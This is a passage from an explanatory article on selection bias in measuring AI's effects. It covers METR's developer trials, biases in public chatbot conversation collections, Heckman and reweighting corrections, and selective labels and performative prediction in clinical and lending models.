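The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. This estimate relies on *parallel trends*, which means that without the AI, the adopters' error rate would have changed by the same amount as the others'. The two groups can start at different levels. Researchers can check whether their error rates changed by the same amount in earlier months, but nobody can observe how the adopters' rate would have changed after March without the AI.

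The assumption often fails because organisations don't adopt AI at random. If clinics with a usual error rate of 8% bought the AI after an unusually bad month at 10%, the rate would probably have fallen without it. The method also fails if another change affects only the adopters, such as when a new manager brings in both the AI and better training.

When an AI is rolled out in waves, clinics that already use it can be a misleading comparison group for those that adopt it later. Suppose the remaining clinics adopt the AI in June, and their errors fall from 8% to 6%. Over the same months, the first clinics' errors fall from 7% to 5% because staff are getting better at using the tool. An analyst who compares the two groups would calculate −2 − (−2) = 0 and conclude that the AI did nothing in the second wave. The analyst should compare each new wave only with clinics that don't yet have the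 AI. Better still, managers who plan to introduce the AI gradually can randomise the order, which turns the roll-out into a trial at little extra cost.

### Imitating a trial with existing records

When the AI is already in use and the only evidence is in the records, researchers can use a method called *target trial emulation*. They first describe the trial they would have liked to run, specifying who could have joined, what each group would have received, when follow-up would have started and which outcome they would have counted. They then arrange the records to resemble that trial as closely as possible.

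In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. To imitate MASAI in a programme like this, researchers could select women due for routine screening and group them by whether a radiologist used AI. They would start follow-up on the day of the reading, count interval cancers over the next two years, and adjust for differences in age, breast density and radiologist.

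This works only if the records include everything that affected both the use of AI and the outcome. Suppose radiologists turn to the AI when a mammogram makes them uneasy. The women in the AI group will then have more cancers, and adjustment can't correct for this if nobody recorded the unease. In the expert panel's summary, two non-randomised studies of AI in breast screening found 17% and 18% more cancers, compared with 29% more in the randomised MASAI trial. It is encouraging that all three found more cancers with AI. But the programmes and software may differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much bias the non-randomised studies contain.

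Writing down the trial first prevents some errors, especially in when follow-up starts. Suppose 1,000 patients start using a health app that has no effect, and 160 of them go to hospital within a year, 100 in the first three months and 60 later. Among 1,000 similar patients without the app, 160 also go to hospital. If an analyst defines a "user" as someone who used the app for three months without going to hospital, 900 patients qualify, and 60 of those go to hospital. That is 6.7%, compared with 16% for non-users, so the app seems to prevent more than half of all hospital stays. In a real trial, follow-up would start when patients got the app, and the early hospital stays would count.

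### METR's first trial of AI coding tools

Even randomisation makes the comparison fair only among the cases that enter a trial. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem with two trials of AI coding tools.

In an earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), every programmer had to build the same simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub's Copilot were 56% faster. Using the same task for everyone made the two groups easier to compare. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled much of the AI's training data.

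METR's trial used real work. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. Listing the tasks before this step matters because AI can change how developers divide up their work. If researchers count finished tasks, a developer who splits one job into three looks three times as productive.

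The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw gap was 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

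Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly good, but they were wrong about AI's effect. This is a strong reason not to rely on users' own estimates when a fair comparison is available.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks checking and cleaning up what it wrote. Several of these reasons wouldn't apply to a new project or unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues warn against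 extending the result to those settings or to later models.

The researchers also considered whether developers who relied heavily on AI had stayed out of the study because they didn't want to give it up for half their tasks. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study for this reason.

### The follow-up that developers avoided

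METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. The design was the same, but the pay was $50 an hour. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
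| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI appeared to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, although neither of the new results rules out no effect. METR doesn't trust the numbers, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and more of them declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

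A simple example shows what this does to the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30:

| | All tasks | Half of the second kind withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where AI saves 5% | 70 (3.5 hours saved) | 70 (3.5 hours saved) |
| Tasks where AI saves 50% | 30 (15 hours saved) | 15 (7.5 hours saved) |
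| Average saving | 18.5 of 100 hours = 18.5% | 11 of 85 hours = 12.9% |

The coin flip still works, so 12.9% is the correct saving for the 85 tasks that the developer submitted, but it understates the 18.5% saving across all of the developer's work. If the developer withheld all 30 tasks of the second kind, the study would find a saving of only 5%. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 18.5%. Likewise, a trial that loses the developers who benefit most will underestimate the average benefit.

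METR concludes that the estimates are probably lower bounds on how much AI speeds up these developers, and that AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse, because developers got less compensation for unwelcome work, and it makes the two trials harder to compare. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the worse selection. But it changed the pay and the tools together, so their effects can't be separated using the trial data alone.

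Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Others ran an AI agent on one task while doing something else, and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. These timing errors could make AI's effect look larger or smaller than it is, so calling the result a "lower bound" depends on a judgement about which problems are largest.

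That judgement also depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI helped overall. But they might still have known which tasks it helped with more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the public data, estimates that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones that benefited most, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

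This weakly supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter. TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced larger differences. The 20% illustrates how much selection could matter under deliberately generous assumptions, and no reanalysis can recover tasks that developers never submitted.

### What METR could do instead

METR lists several alternatives, most of which have drawbacks of their own. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, so that developers would accept working without AI for a while. This seems the most direct fix, but it would cost more and might miss benefits that take time to appear. Giving everyone a fixed task would prevent developers from withholding tasks, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing.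 This would also make withholding less of a problem, but it would probably put off even more developers, and the results would be less precise.

The other options are questionnaires, automated tests of AI agents and records of ordinary use. Records can avoid the recruitment problem but tend to have the opposite bias, because people use AI where it helps most. As Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* explains, savings on logged queries will therefore probably overstate the savings on that whole category of work. In the example above, a developer who used AI only for the second kind of task would log savings of 50%, although AI saved only 15% of their total working time.

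Records of use also lack a comparison group, so someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Anthropic used its model Claude to do this for 100,000 conversations, which gave an estimated 80% reduction in time per task. METR (2026) made similar estimates from 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI, a research group that also used language models as judges, says its estimate falls short of causal evidence because it lacks a counterfactual.

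There is a second reason why such figures run high. When AI makes some work cheap, people do more of it, including work they would never have bothered with before. METR distinguishes two measures:

**Uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks took without AI ÷ time they would take with AI**

**Uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI**

Suppose fixing a bug takes an hour with or without AI, while building a dashboard takes 10 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Before AI, a developer spends a 40-hour week on 30 bugs and 1 dashboard. With AI, the same work would take 31 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 40 ÷ 31, or about 1.3. But the developer now chooses to fix 20 bugs and build 20 dashboards. Without AI, that would take 220 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 220 ÷ 40, or 5.5. This overstates how much more useful the developer has become,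 because most of those dashboards weren't worth 10 hours each. METR (2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the work lies between the two figures. Records of current work give the higher figure, the uplift on new tasks.

After the second trial, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026, asking how much AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording, and 3 times the speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who answered may be unusual. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates. METR also examined seven people who had claimed very large gains. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. In September 2026, METR's *Featured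 Research* page still had this survey at the top and listed no new trial of developers.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead estimates the effect from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output there, though he says that others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. This is a strong assumption, because lines of code grew far more than releases did in the study by Demirer and colleagues.

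## Whose use is missing from records of AI use?

Records of ordinary use avoid the recruitment problem in METR's second trial, but they can have their own selection bias. Researchers see a chatbot conversation only if the user agrees to share it or the company that runs the chatbot studies its own logs.

### Three public collections of conversations

AI companies rarely publish their logs, so outside researchers often use three public collections called WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analyses all three and warns that none is a random sample of AI users.

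| Collection | Whose conversations it contains | Period | Conversations | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People who used a free chatbot and agreed to publication | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3.2 million | People who used ChatGPT directly |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free site for trying out models | April to August 2023 | 1 million | People using a finished product; all later models |
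| ShareChat | People who made a public link to a chat | April 2023 to October 2025 | 143,000 | Chats that nobody wanted to publish |

For WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect the chats anonymously. The offer was probably less attractive to people who already had a subscription or wanted to discuss something confidential. The chatbot was also hosted on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers.

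Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tested how unusual WildChat's users are. Tomlinson works at Microsoft, and they had access to the logs of its chatbot Bing Copilot, from which they sampled about 12,000 people who used it between April and September 2024. Among Copilot users, those who were active on more days also wrote more complex messages and did more professional work. WildChat's users mostly resembled the heaviest Copilot users, even if they appeared on only a few days. The two sources also disagreed about how use was changing:

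| Purpose of conversation | Copilot, start to end | WildChat, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62% to 49% | 32% to 17% |
| Gathering information on a complex question | 13% to 19% | 23% to 11% |
| Generating text | 6% to 12% | 23% to 55% |

Someone who looked only at WildChat would conclude that people were giving up on AI for research, but Copilot's logs show the opposite. Some of this difference arises because Copilot is attached to a search engine and the WildChat figures start a year earlier, not because of who was sampled. Copilot's users aren't typical of all AI users either, so the comparison shows that WildChat is unusual but doesn't show what a representative sample would look like.

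From September 2024, WildChat contains bursts of near-identical requests, such as translations, that probably came from people's software rather than conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything after that point. They also dropped 3,099 internet addresses that looked like shared networks, which were under 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations.

A few heavy users can dominate any rate per conversation. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of the English conversations in an early WildChat release involved writing fiction. Heavy users produced most of it, so this doesn't mean that a third of users write fiction. One person returned more than 30 times to the same story about a time-travelling news editor.

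According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version of WildChat's latest release contains only conversations that weren't flagged as toxic. Anyone who used it to estimate how often chats turn toxic would get an answer close to zero, because the publisher had already removed the flagged conversations.

### Visitors who came to test the models

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which introduced the second collection, stresses that the collection's questions come from real people. But they asked them on a site for trying out and comparing 25 models, and people testing a model behave differently from people who want to get something done.

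People also choose different models for different purposes. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) report that a moderation filter flagged users' messages for harassment or hate in 0.5% of conversations with Anthropic's Claude 1 and 7.2% of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. The difference may reflect what people chose each model for, rather than the open model provoking its users.

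Zeng and colleagues checked this by separating each user's opening message from the later ones, since a model's answers can't have provoked a message sent before them. Rates for opening messages differed between models by a factor of 15, even after duplicates were removed, and rates for later messages differed by a factor of about 7. Most of the gap between models therefore came from who used each one or what they decided to try on it.

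The same thing could distort any comparison of models' outcomes in this collection. It is hard to correct because the release contains no timestamps or user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026) points out. Researchers can't tell whether the same person tried several models, or adjust for who used each one.

### Chats that people chose to publish

For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for links that people had created to share their chats. One advantage over WildChat is that people didn't know during the conversation that researchers would read it. But the data include only conversations that people thought were worth sharing and whose links were archived.

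The collection is also uneven across chatbots. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of the 142,808 conversations (72%) and Claude for 946 (0.7%). These figures reflect how people share links and what the archive saved, so they don't measure the chatbots' popularity.

Yan and colleagues used a language model to judge how often each chatbot fully dealt with what the user wanted. Claude came first at 88%, followed by ChatGPT at 83% and Gemini at 77%, with the search assistant Perplexity last at 67%. Users' sharing habits alone could produce such a ranking, even if the chatbots performed equally well. Suppose two chatbots each satisfy 70% of requests. Users of the first share 1% of their chats regardless of how they went, while users of the second share 2% of successful chats and 1% of the others. Among shared chats, the success rate would be 70% for the first chatbot and 82% for the second.

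People may also be less willing to share chats that embarrass them. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in the original WildChat. Yan and colleagues present the lower rate as a strength of their collection. It may be a strength for training a model, but it also means that ShareChat may understate how often people make toxic requests.

### Company reports

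AI companies can see far more use than any of these collections contain. Zu cites OpenAI's figures of about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users and 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. In its study of this use, OpenAI classified 49% of messages as asking for an explanation or advice, 40% as getting a task done and 11% as expressing something. The study covered only consumer use, so it leaves out the accounts that businesses buy for their staff.

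Anthropic's Economic Index covers Claude, and its June 2026 edition classified 93% of conversations as producing something, such as an explanation or a document. The two companies sort conversations into different categories, so readers can't combine their reports to describe AI use in general. The results can also depend on whether a company excludes deleted chats or users who have opted out of data sharing. People might well delete the conversations they regret.

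Hicke and Tomlinson's study shows how much a sample can leave out even when researchers work from the company's own logs. They included only logs from the English-language version of Copilot. They also excluded anyone who had used it in the first three months of 2024, because they wanted to follow new users from the start. That exclusion made sense for their question, but their results provide little evidence about people who had already been using Copilot for a year.

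Their study also found that a trend in the logs can come from a change in who is using the product. Over six months, requests to Copilot became longer and more complex overall. Individual users' requests changed only about a third as much, and most of the trend came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. If a company releases a new model during such a period and its users' results improve, the improvement may be due to the new users rather than the model.

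Comparing company figures with a public collection of conversations doesn't show which is right. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares WildChat's Australian conversations with OpenAI's global usage data, and cautions that the two may differ in period, users and method of classification. Any gap between them could come from these differences rather than from anything particular to Australians.

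### Donated histories and feedback buttons

Researchers can also ask people for their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection of donated ChatGPT histories, which people obtained through their right to request their data under the EU's GDPR. These histories can show how one person's use changes over time. But each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes people who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up. Only 837 WildChat users met the same requirements.

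Every user sees a chatbot's feedback buttons, but few press them, and those who do may have had unusual experiences. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are bad. If 5% of users press thumbs-down after a bad answer and 1% press thumbs-up after a good one, the company gets 25 thumbs-down and 95 thumbs-up. Thumbs-down would then make up 21% of the ratings, although only 5% of the answers were bad. If unhappy users left without rating, the ratings would instead understate the share of bad answers.

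Conversation logs also lack the reactions of users who leave. WildChat contains no ratings, so researchers have to infer from the next message whether the user was satisfied with an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified nearly half a million such messages by whether the user accepted, questioned or disputed the answer. They had to exclude every answer that got no reply, so their data omit users who left after spotting a mistake as well as those who left because they had exactly what they needed.

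### Why a larger sample doesn't solve the problem

Three million conversations sounds like enough to overcome a few unusual users. An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 explains why it may not be:

**Error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ***

The error is the average outcome in the records minus the true average. Here *f* is the share of all cases that get recorded, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across all cases. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation between a case's outcome and whether it gets recorded. In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero.

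The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The recorded average differs from the true one by the covariance between being recorded and the outcome, divided by *f*. That covariance equals *ρ* × *σ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the formula.

Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot and 1% of them lead to harm. Researchers obtain 100,000 of the conversations, so *f* is 10%. Suppose also that *ρ* is −0.02. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 1% rate is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995, and √(0.9/0.1) is 3. The error is therefore −0.02 × 3 × 0.0995, which is about −0.006. The researchers will find a harm rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%.

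They would have no reason to suspect this. The usual margin of error for 100,000 records is only 0.04 percentage points, so they would report a rate between 0.36% and 0.44%. The real error is 15 times that margin, as large as the typical error in a random sample of only about 280 conversations.

A correlation of −0.02 sounds negligible, but the counts behind it don't:

| Conversations | Total | Recorded | Share recorded |
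|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 403 | 4.0% |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 99,597 | 10.1% |

Harmful conversations are 2.5 times less likely to be recorded than other conversations. That could easily happen if people prefer not to share conversations that went badly. The correlation between harm and being recorded looks small because harm is rare. Even if none of the harmful conversations were recorded, it would be only −0.034.

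Collecting more records of the same kind makes a biased estimate look more precise. If there were ten million conversations and researchers obtained a million, with the same correlation, they would still find 0.4%, but their margin of error would shrink to about 0.01 percentage points. Recording a larger share of conversations reduces the bias. If half were recorded and the correlation stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 0.8%.

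Outsiders get far less than half of the records. WildChat contains about 5.2 million exchanges collected over more than two years, which is roughly 0.03% of the messages ChatGPT received in a single week of 2025. At that share, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 59 instead of 3, so a correlation of only −0.001 would produce the same error as in the example.

Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the records alone, because it depends on the outcomes of the missing cases. It also differs between outcomes, so WildChat might be a reasonable guide to how long people's messages are but a poor one to how often a chatbot harms people.

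### A study in which 237 people donated their chats

Researchers can sometimes find out how users who donate their chat histories differ from those who don't. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The researchers paid $4 for the survey and offered another $20 to anyone who shared their chat history. Only 237 people (21%) did, but they supplied 464,687 messages.

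Since everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with non-donors. Single people had about 49% higher odds of donating than others with similar answers. Long-standing users and people who told chatbots more about themselves were also more likely to donate. People with higher well-being, the outcome under study, were less likely to donate. Heavy users donated less according to the paper's regression table but more according to the text beside it.

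Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences with a *Heckman selection model*, named after the economist James Heckman. It has two equations. The first predicts each person's chance of donating, here from their age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used the service. The second predicts well-being among the donors, with an extra term for the fact that they donated:

**Expected well-being of a donor = prediction for similar people + *c* × *λ***

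The value of *λ* is larger for donors who seemed unlikely to donate, because they probably had a strong reason that the survey didn't measure. It is 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance of donating and 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance. The number *c*, which the model estimates from the data, describes how these hidden reasons are related to well-being. If *c* were −0.5, the model would estimate that the unlikely donor's well-being was 0.7 points lower than that of similar people in general, and the likely donor's about 0.2 points lower. It could then remove these differences when estimating how chatbot use relates to well-being.

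This model can correct for differences that nobody measured, but it needs strong assumptions. The hidden influences on donating and on well-being have to follow a particular bell-shaped pattern. The model is also much more reliable if it includes a variable that affects whether people donate but has no other connection to their well-being. Zhang and colleagues didn't have such a variable, since everything in their first equation also appears in the second, so their correction depends heavily on the assumed pattern. They could have created one by randomly assigning half of the participants to be offered $10 for their chats and the other half $30.

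The correction also accounts only for which survey respondents donated conversations. It can't correct for differences between people recruited through a paid survey site and Character.AI users as a whole. It also can't recover what donors left out, since they could choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive passages.

The study's best-supported finding is that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. This link appeared in both the full survey and the corrected analysis of donated chats, so it is less likely to come only from differences between people who donated chats and people who didn't. The survey also linked heavier chatbot use in general to higher well-being, but the analysis of the chats didn't. The companionship finding still doesn't show that companion chatbots make people unhappy, because unhappy people may be the ones who seek them out.

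### Reweighting to known totals

A simpler correction is to give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented. Suppose 80% of the conversations in a collection come from heavy users, while a reliable survey finds that heavy users account for only 20% of all conversations:

| Users | Share of collection | True share | Harm rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
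| Light | 20% | 80% | 2% | 4 |

The raw harm rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.8%. Using the true shares, it is 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 2%, or 1.7%, more than twice as high. Correcting the shares makes the estimate less precise, because a few light users now determine most of the result. A thousand conversations weighted this way provide about as much information as 310 with equal weights.

Reweighting works well when researchers have created the imbalance themselves. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 Copilot users for each number of active days to get enough heavy users to study. Microsoft has the full logs, so it knows how common each group is and could undo the imbalance, but nobody has comparable records of everyone who uses chatbots.

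The method also assumes that the light users in the collection resemble the light users outside it. If light users who come to harm don't share their chats, the 2% in the table is too low, and giving it more weight won't correct it. Weighting also can't account for a group that is missing completely, because the collection has no data on that group.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, provide evidence that the usual categories miss much of the difference between collections of conversations. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. They then selected conversations from pairs of collections so that both had the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-up behaviour and lengths, which has a similar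 effect to reweighting. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two collections apart fell by only 3 to 6 points and remained between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Two collections can therefore match on every category a researcher thinks to check and still contain noticeably different conversations. Reweighted outcomes could be accurate even so, because the classifier may be picking up habits of phrasing unrelated to whether the chatbot helped.

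### Comparing collections with different biases

Instead of correcting one collection, researchers can ask the same question of several. Zu did this with 4.3 million conversations, using language models to identify those in which the user raised something political, from elections to help with a government form:

| Collection | Political conversations | Share of those in which the user takes a position |
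|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | 18.7% | 27.8% |

The share of conversations about politics is more than five times as high in ShareChat as in WildChat. Zu's figure for all three collections together is 3.9%, which is low mainly because WildChat supplies three-quarters of the conversations. Weighting the collections equally would give 8.6%. Zu recognises that neither figure describes AI users in general. After adjusting for differences in model, language, length, topic and purpose, political conversations in ShareChat were still 17 percentage points more likely than those in WildChat to contain a position.

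Other conclusions held in all three collections. Longer conversations were more likely to be political, and people asked for information or help far more often than they argued. Even in ShareChat, opinion and argument made up only a quarter of political messages. Since people probably publish opinionated chats more readily than routine ones, this is fairly strong evidence that most political use is practical.

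Some results can't be checked against other collections. Zu found that American users became 8.5 points more likely to take a position in political chats just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. Only WildChat records both times and places, so the other two collections couldn't confirm the result.

The gap between the collections is larger for some questions than for others. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 30.3% of the checkable answers they replied to in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, a much smaller gap than for politics. A biased collection can also be useful for rougher questions. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that WildChat gave coarse but useful information about which of a model's failures were more common.

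Comparing the three collections doesn't show which one is closest to the truth, and they may share the same bias even where they agree. All three are missing people who would never let a stranger read their chats. If AI does the most harm in those people's conversations, every collection will understate the harm.

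## What if the AI's own decisions determine which outcomes are seen?

A chatbot's users often decide which of their conversations researchers see. But when an AI system approves loans or raises alarms, its output can affect which outcomes get recorded. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid. If an alarm prompts a nurse to save a patient, the hospital's records show a recovery, which can make the alarm look false.

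### Decisions that hide the outcome

Researchers call the bank's problem *selective labels*. A label is a recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a model, and here labels exist only for cases that received a certain decision. Suppose an AI approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants and 40 of them default. The 5% default rate covers only the people the AI approved, so it can't show whether the AI was right to reject the other 200. An AI that turns away many reliable customers could still have a low default rate.

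Selective labels can also make a good system look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained three models on Stanford medical records to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, so that doctors could skip tests with predictable results. The researchers then simulated doctors skipping those tests, which removed the easy cases from the records and left the hard ones. The models' measured performance on the remaining cases fell by up to 20%, though the models hadn't changed. A hospital that relied on such a measurement could scrap a tool that was working as intended.

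The measure in that simulation was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random abnormal case than to a random normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Whether selection distorts a measure depends on how cases are selected. In a separate simulation by Corbin and colleagues, a model had an AUROC of 0.84 across all cases. It appeared to be 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have a recorded outcome, and 0.91 when easy ones were, but the model's risk estimates still matched how often the outcome occurred. When selection depended on the outcome, AUROC stayed at 0.84, but the risk estimates wrongly looked too high or too low.

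### Responses that change the outcome

Suppose an alarm flags 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without extra care. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 300 from deteriorating. The records then show 150 patients deteriorating, so the alarm appears to have been right 15% of the time instead of 30%.

Every patient has a recorded outcome, but it's the outcome with treatment, whereas the alarm predicted what would happen without treatment. The alarm therefore looks less accurate when the treatment works better. If staff saved 80% of the 300, the alarm would appear to be right only 6% of the time, while a hospital where everyone ignored the same alarm would record 30%. Ranking the hospitals by the alarm's apparent accuracy would put the one that ignored it first.

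Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it was. If a bank charges higher interest to borrowers its AI rates as risky, the larger payments may push some of them into default.

### Retraining on altered records

Developers often keep models up to date by retraining them on recent records. If a model has influenced those records, it learns partly from its own effects. This is a case of *performative prediction*, in which predictions change the outcomes they are about.

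Suppose the hospital's alarm sounds whenever a patient's estimated risk is 20% or more. After retraining on the new records, the model estimates the risk for similar patients at 15% and stops flagging them. They no longer get the extra care, so 30% of them deteriorate, and after the next retraining the alarm sounds for such patients again. The model could keep alternating, leaving these patients unprotected half of the time.

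In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the process with records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. One model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the deaths it correctly predicted, they changed the record to survival, as though staff had acted on the warning and saved the patient. They then retrained the model on data that included those changes.

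At the lowest rate the researchers tried, the warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had predicted. After one retraining, AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no effect on patients. The researchers had set each version to catch 90% of deaths, and doing so now produced about 730 false alarms per 1,000 patients who would survive, up from about 560.

Some of that drop could come from another assumption Vaid and colleagues made, that staff would neglect some patients the model had cleared. To reflect this, they turned 1% of correct "safe" predictions into deaths. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients would otherwise die and the model catches 900 of them, saving 5% of those 900 changes 45 records. If the model also correctly clears 44% of the 9,000 survivors, neglect changes about 40 more, which is nearly as many. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does damage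 even with little or no neglect, but their main figures combine both effects.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, a model that warned of kidney injury prevented some deaths from it. The training data for a new mortality model contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its average precision, which depends more on how many of its alarms are correct, fell by more than a quarter.

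The researchers tried telling the model which patients had received care because of a prediction, and tried leaving those patients out. Neither remedy fully solved the problem, and both require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start doing this immediately. The study is a preprint, and because it is a simulation, it shows that retraining can go wrong this way but not how often it does in real hospitals. Models that diagnose an existing condition are safer, since later treatment can't change what the patient already had.

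### What lenient judges reveal

In the United States, judges decide whether many defendants await trial in jail or at home. Only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new crime, so these outcomes are selective labels. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City records to test whether an algorithm could predict the outcomes better than judges did. In the simulations, using the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

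Those figures depend on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. But judges see things that the data omit, such as how a defendant acts in court. If they jail people who seem dangerous in person, the jailed defendants are riskier than released ones who look the same on paper, and the figures would overstate the algorithm's gains.

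*Contraction*, a method that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem*, avoids much of this guesswork by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. Take two imaginary judges who receive their cases at random:

| Judge | Cases | Released | Missed their court date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 800 | 70 |

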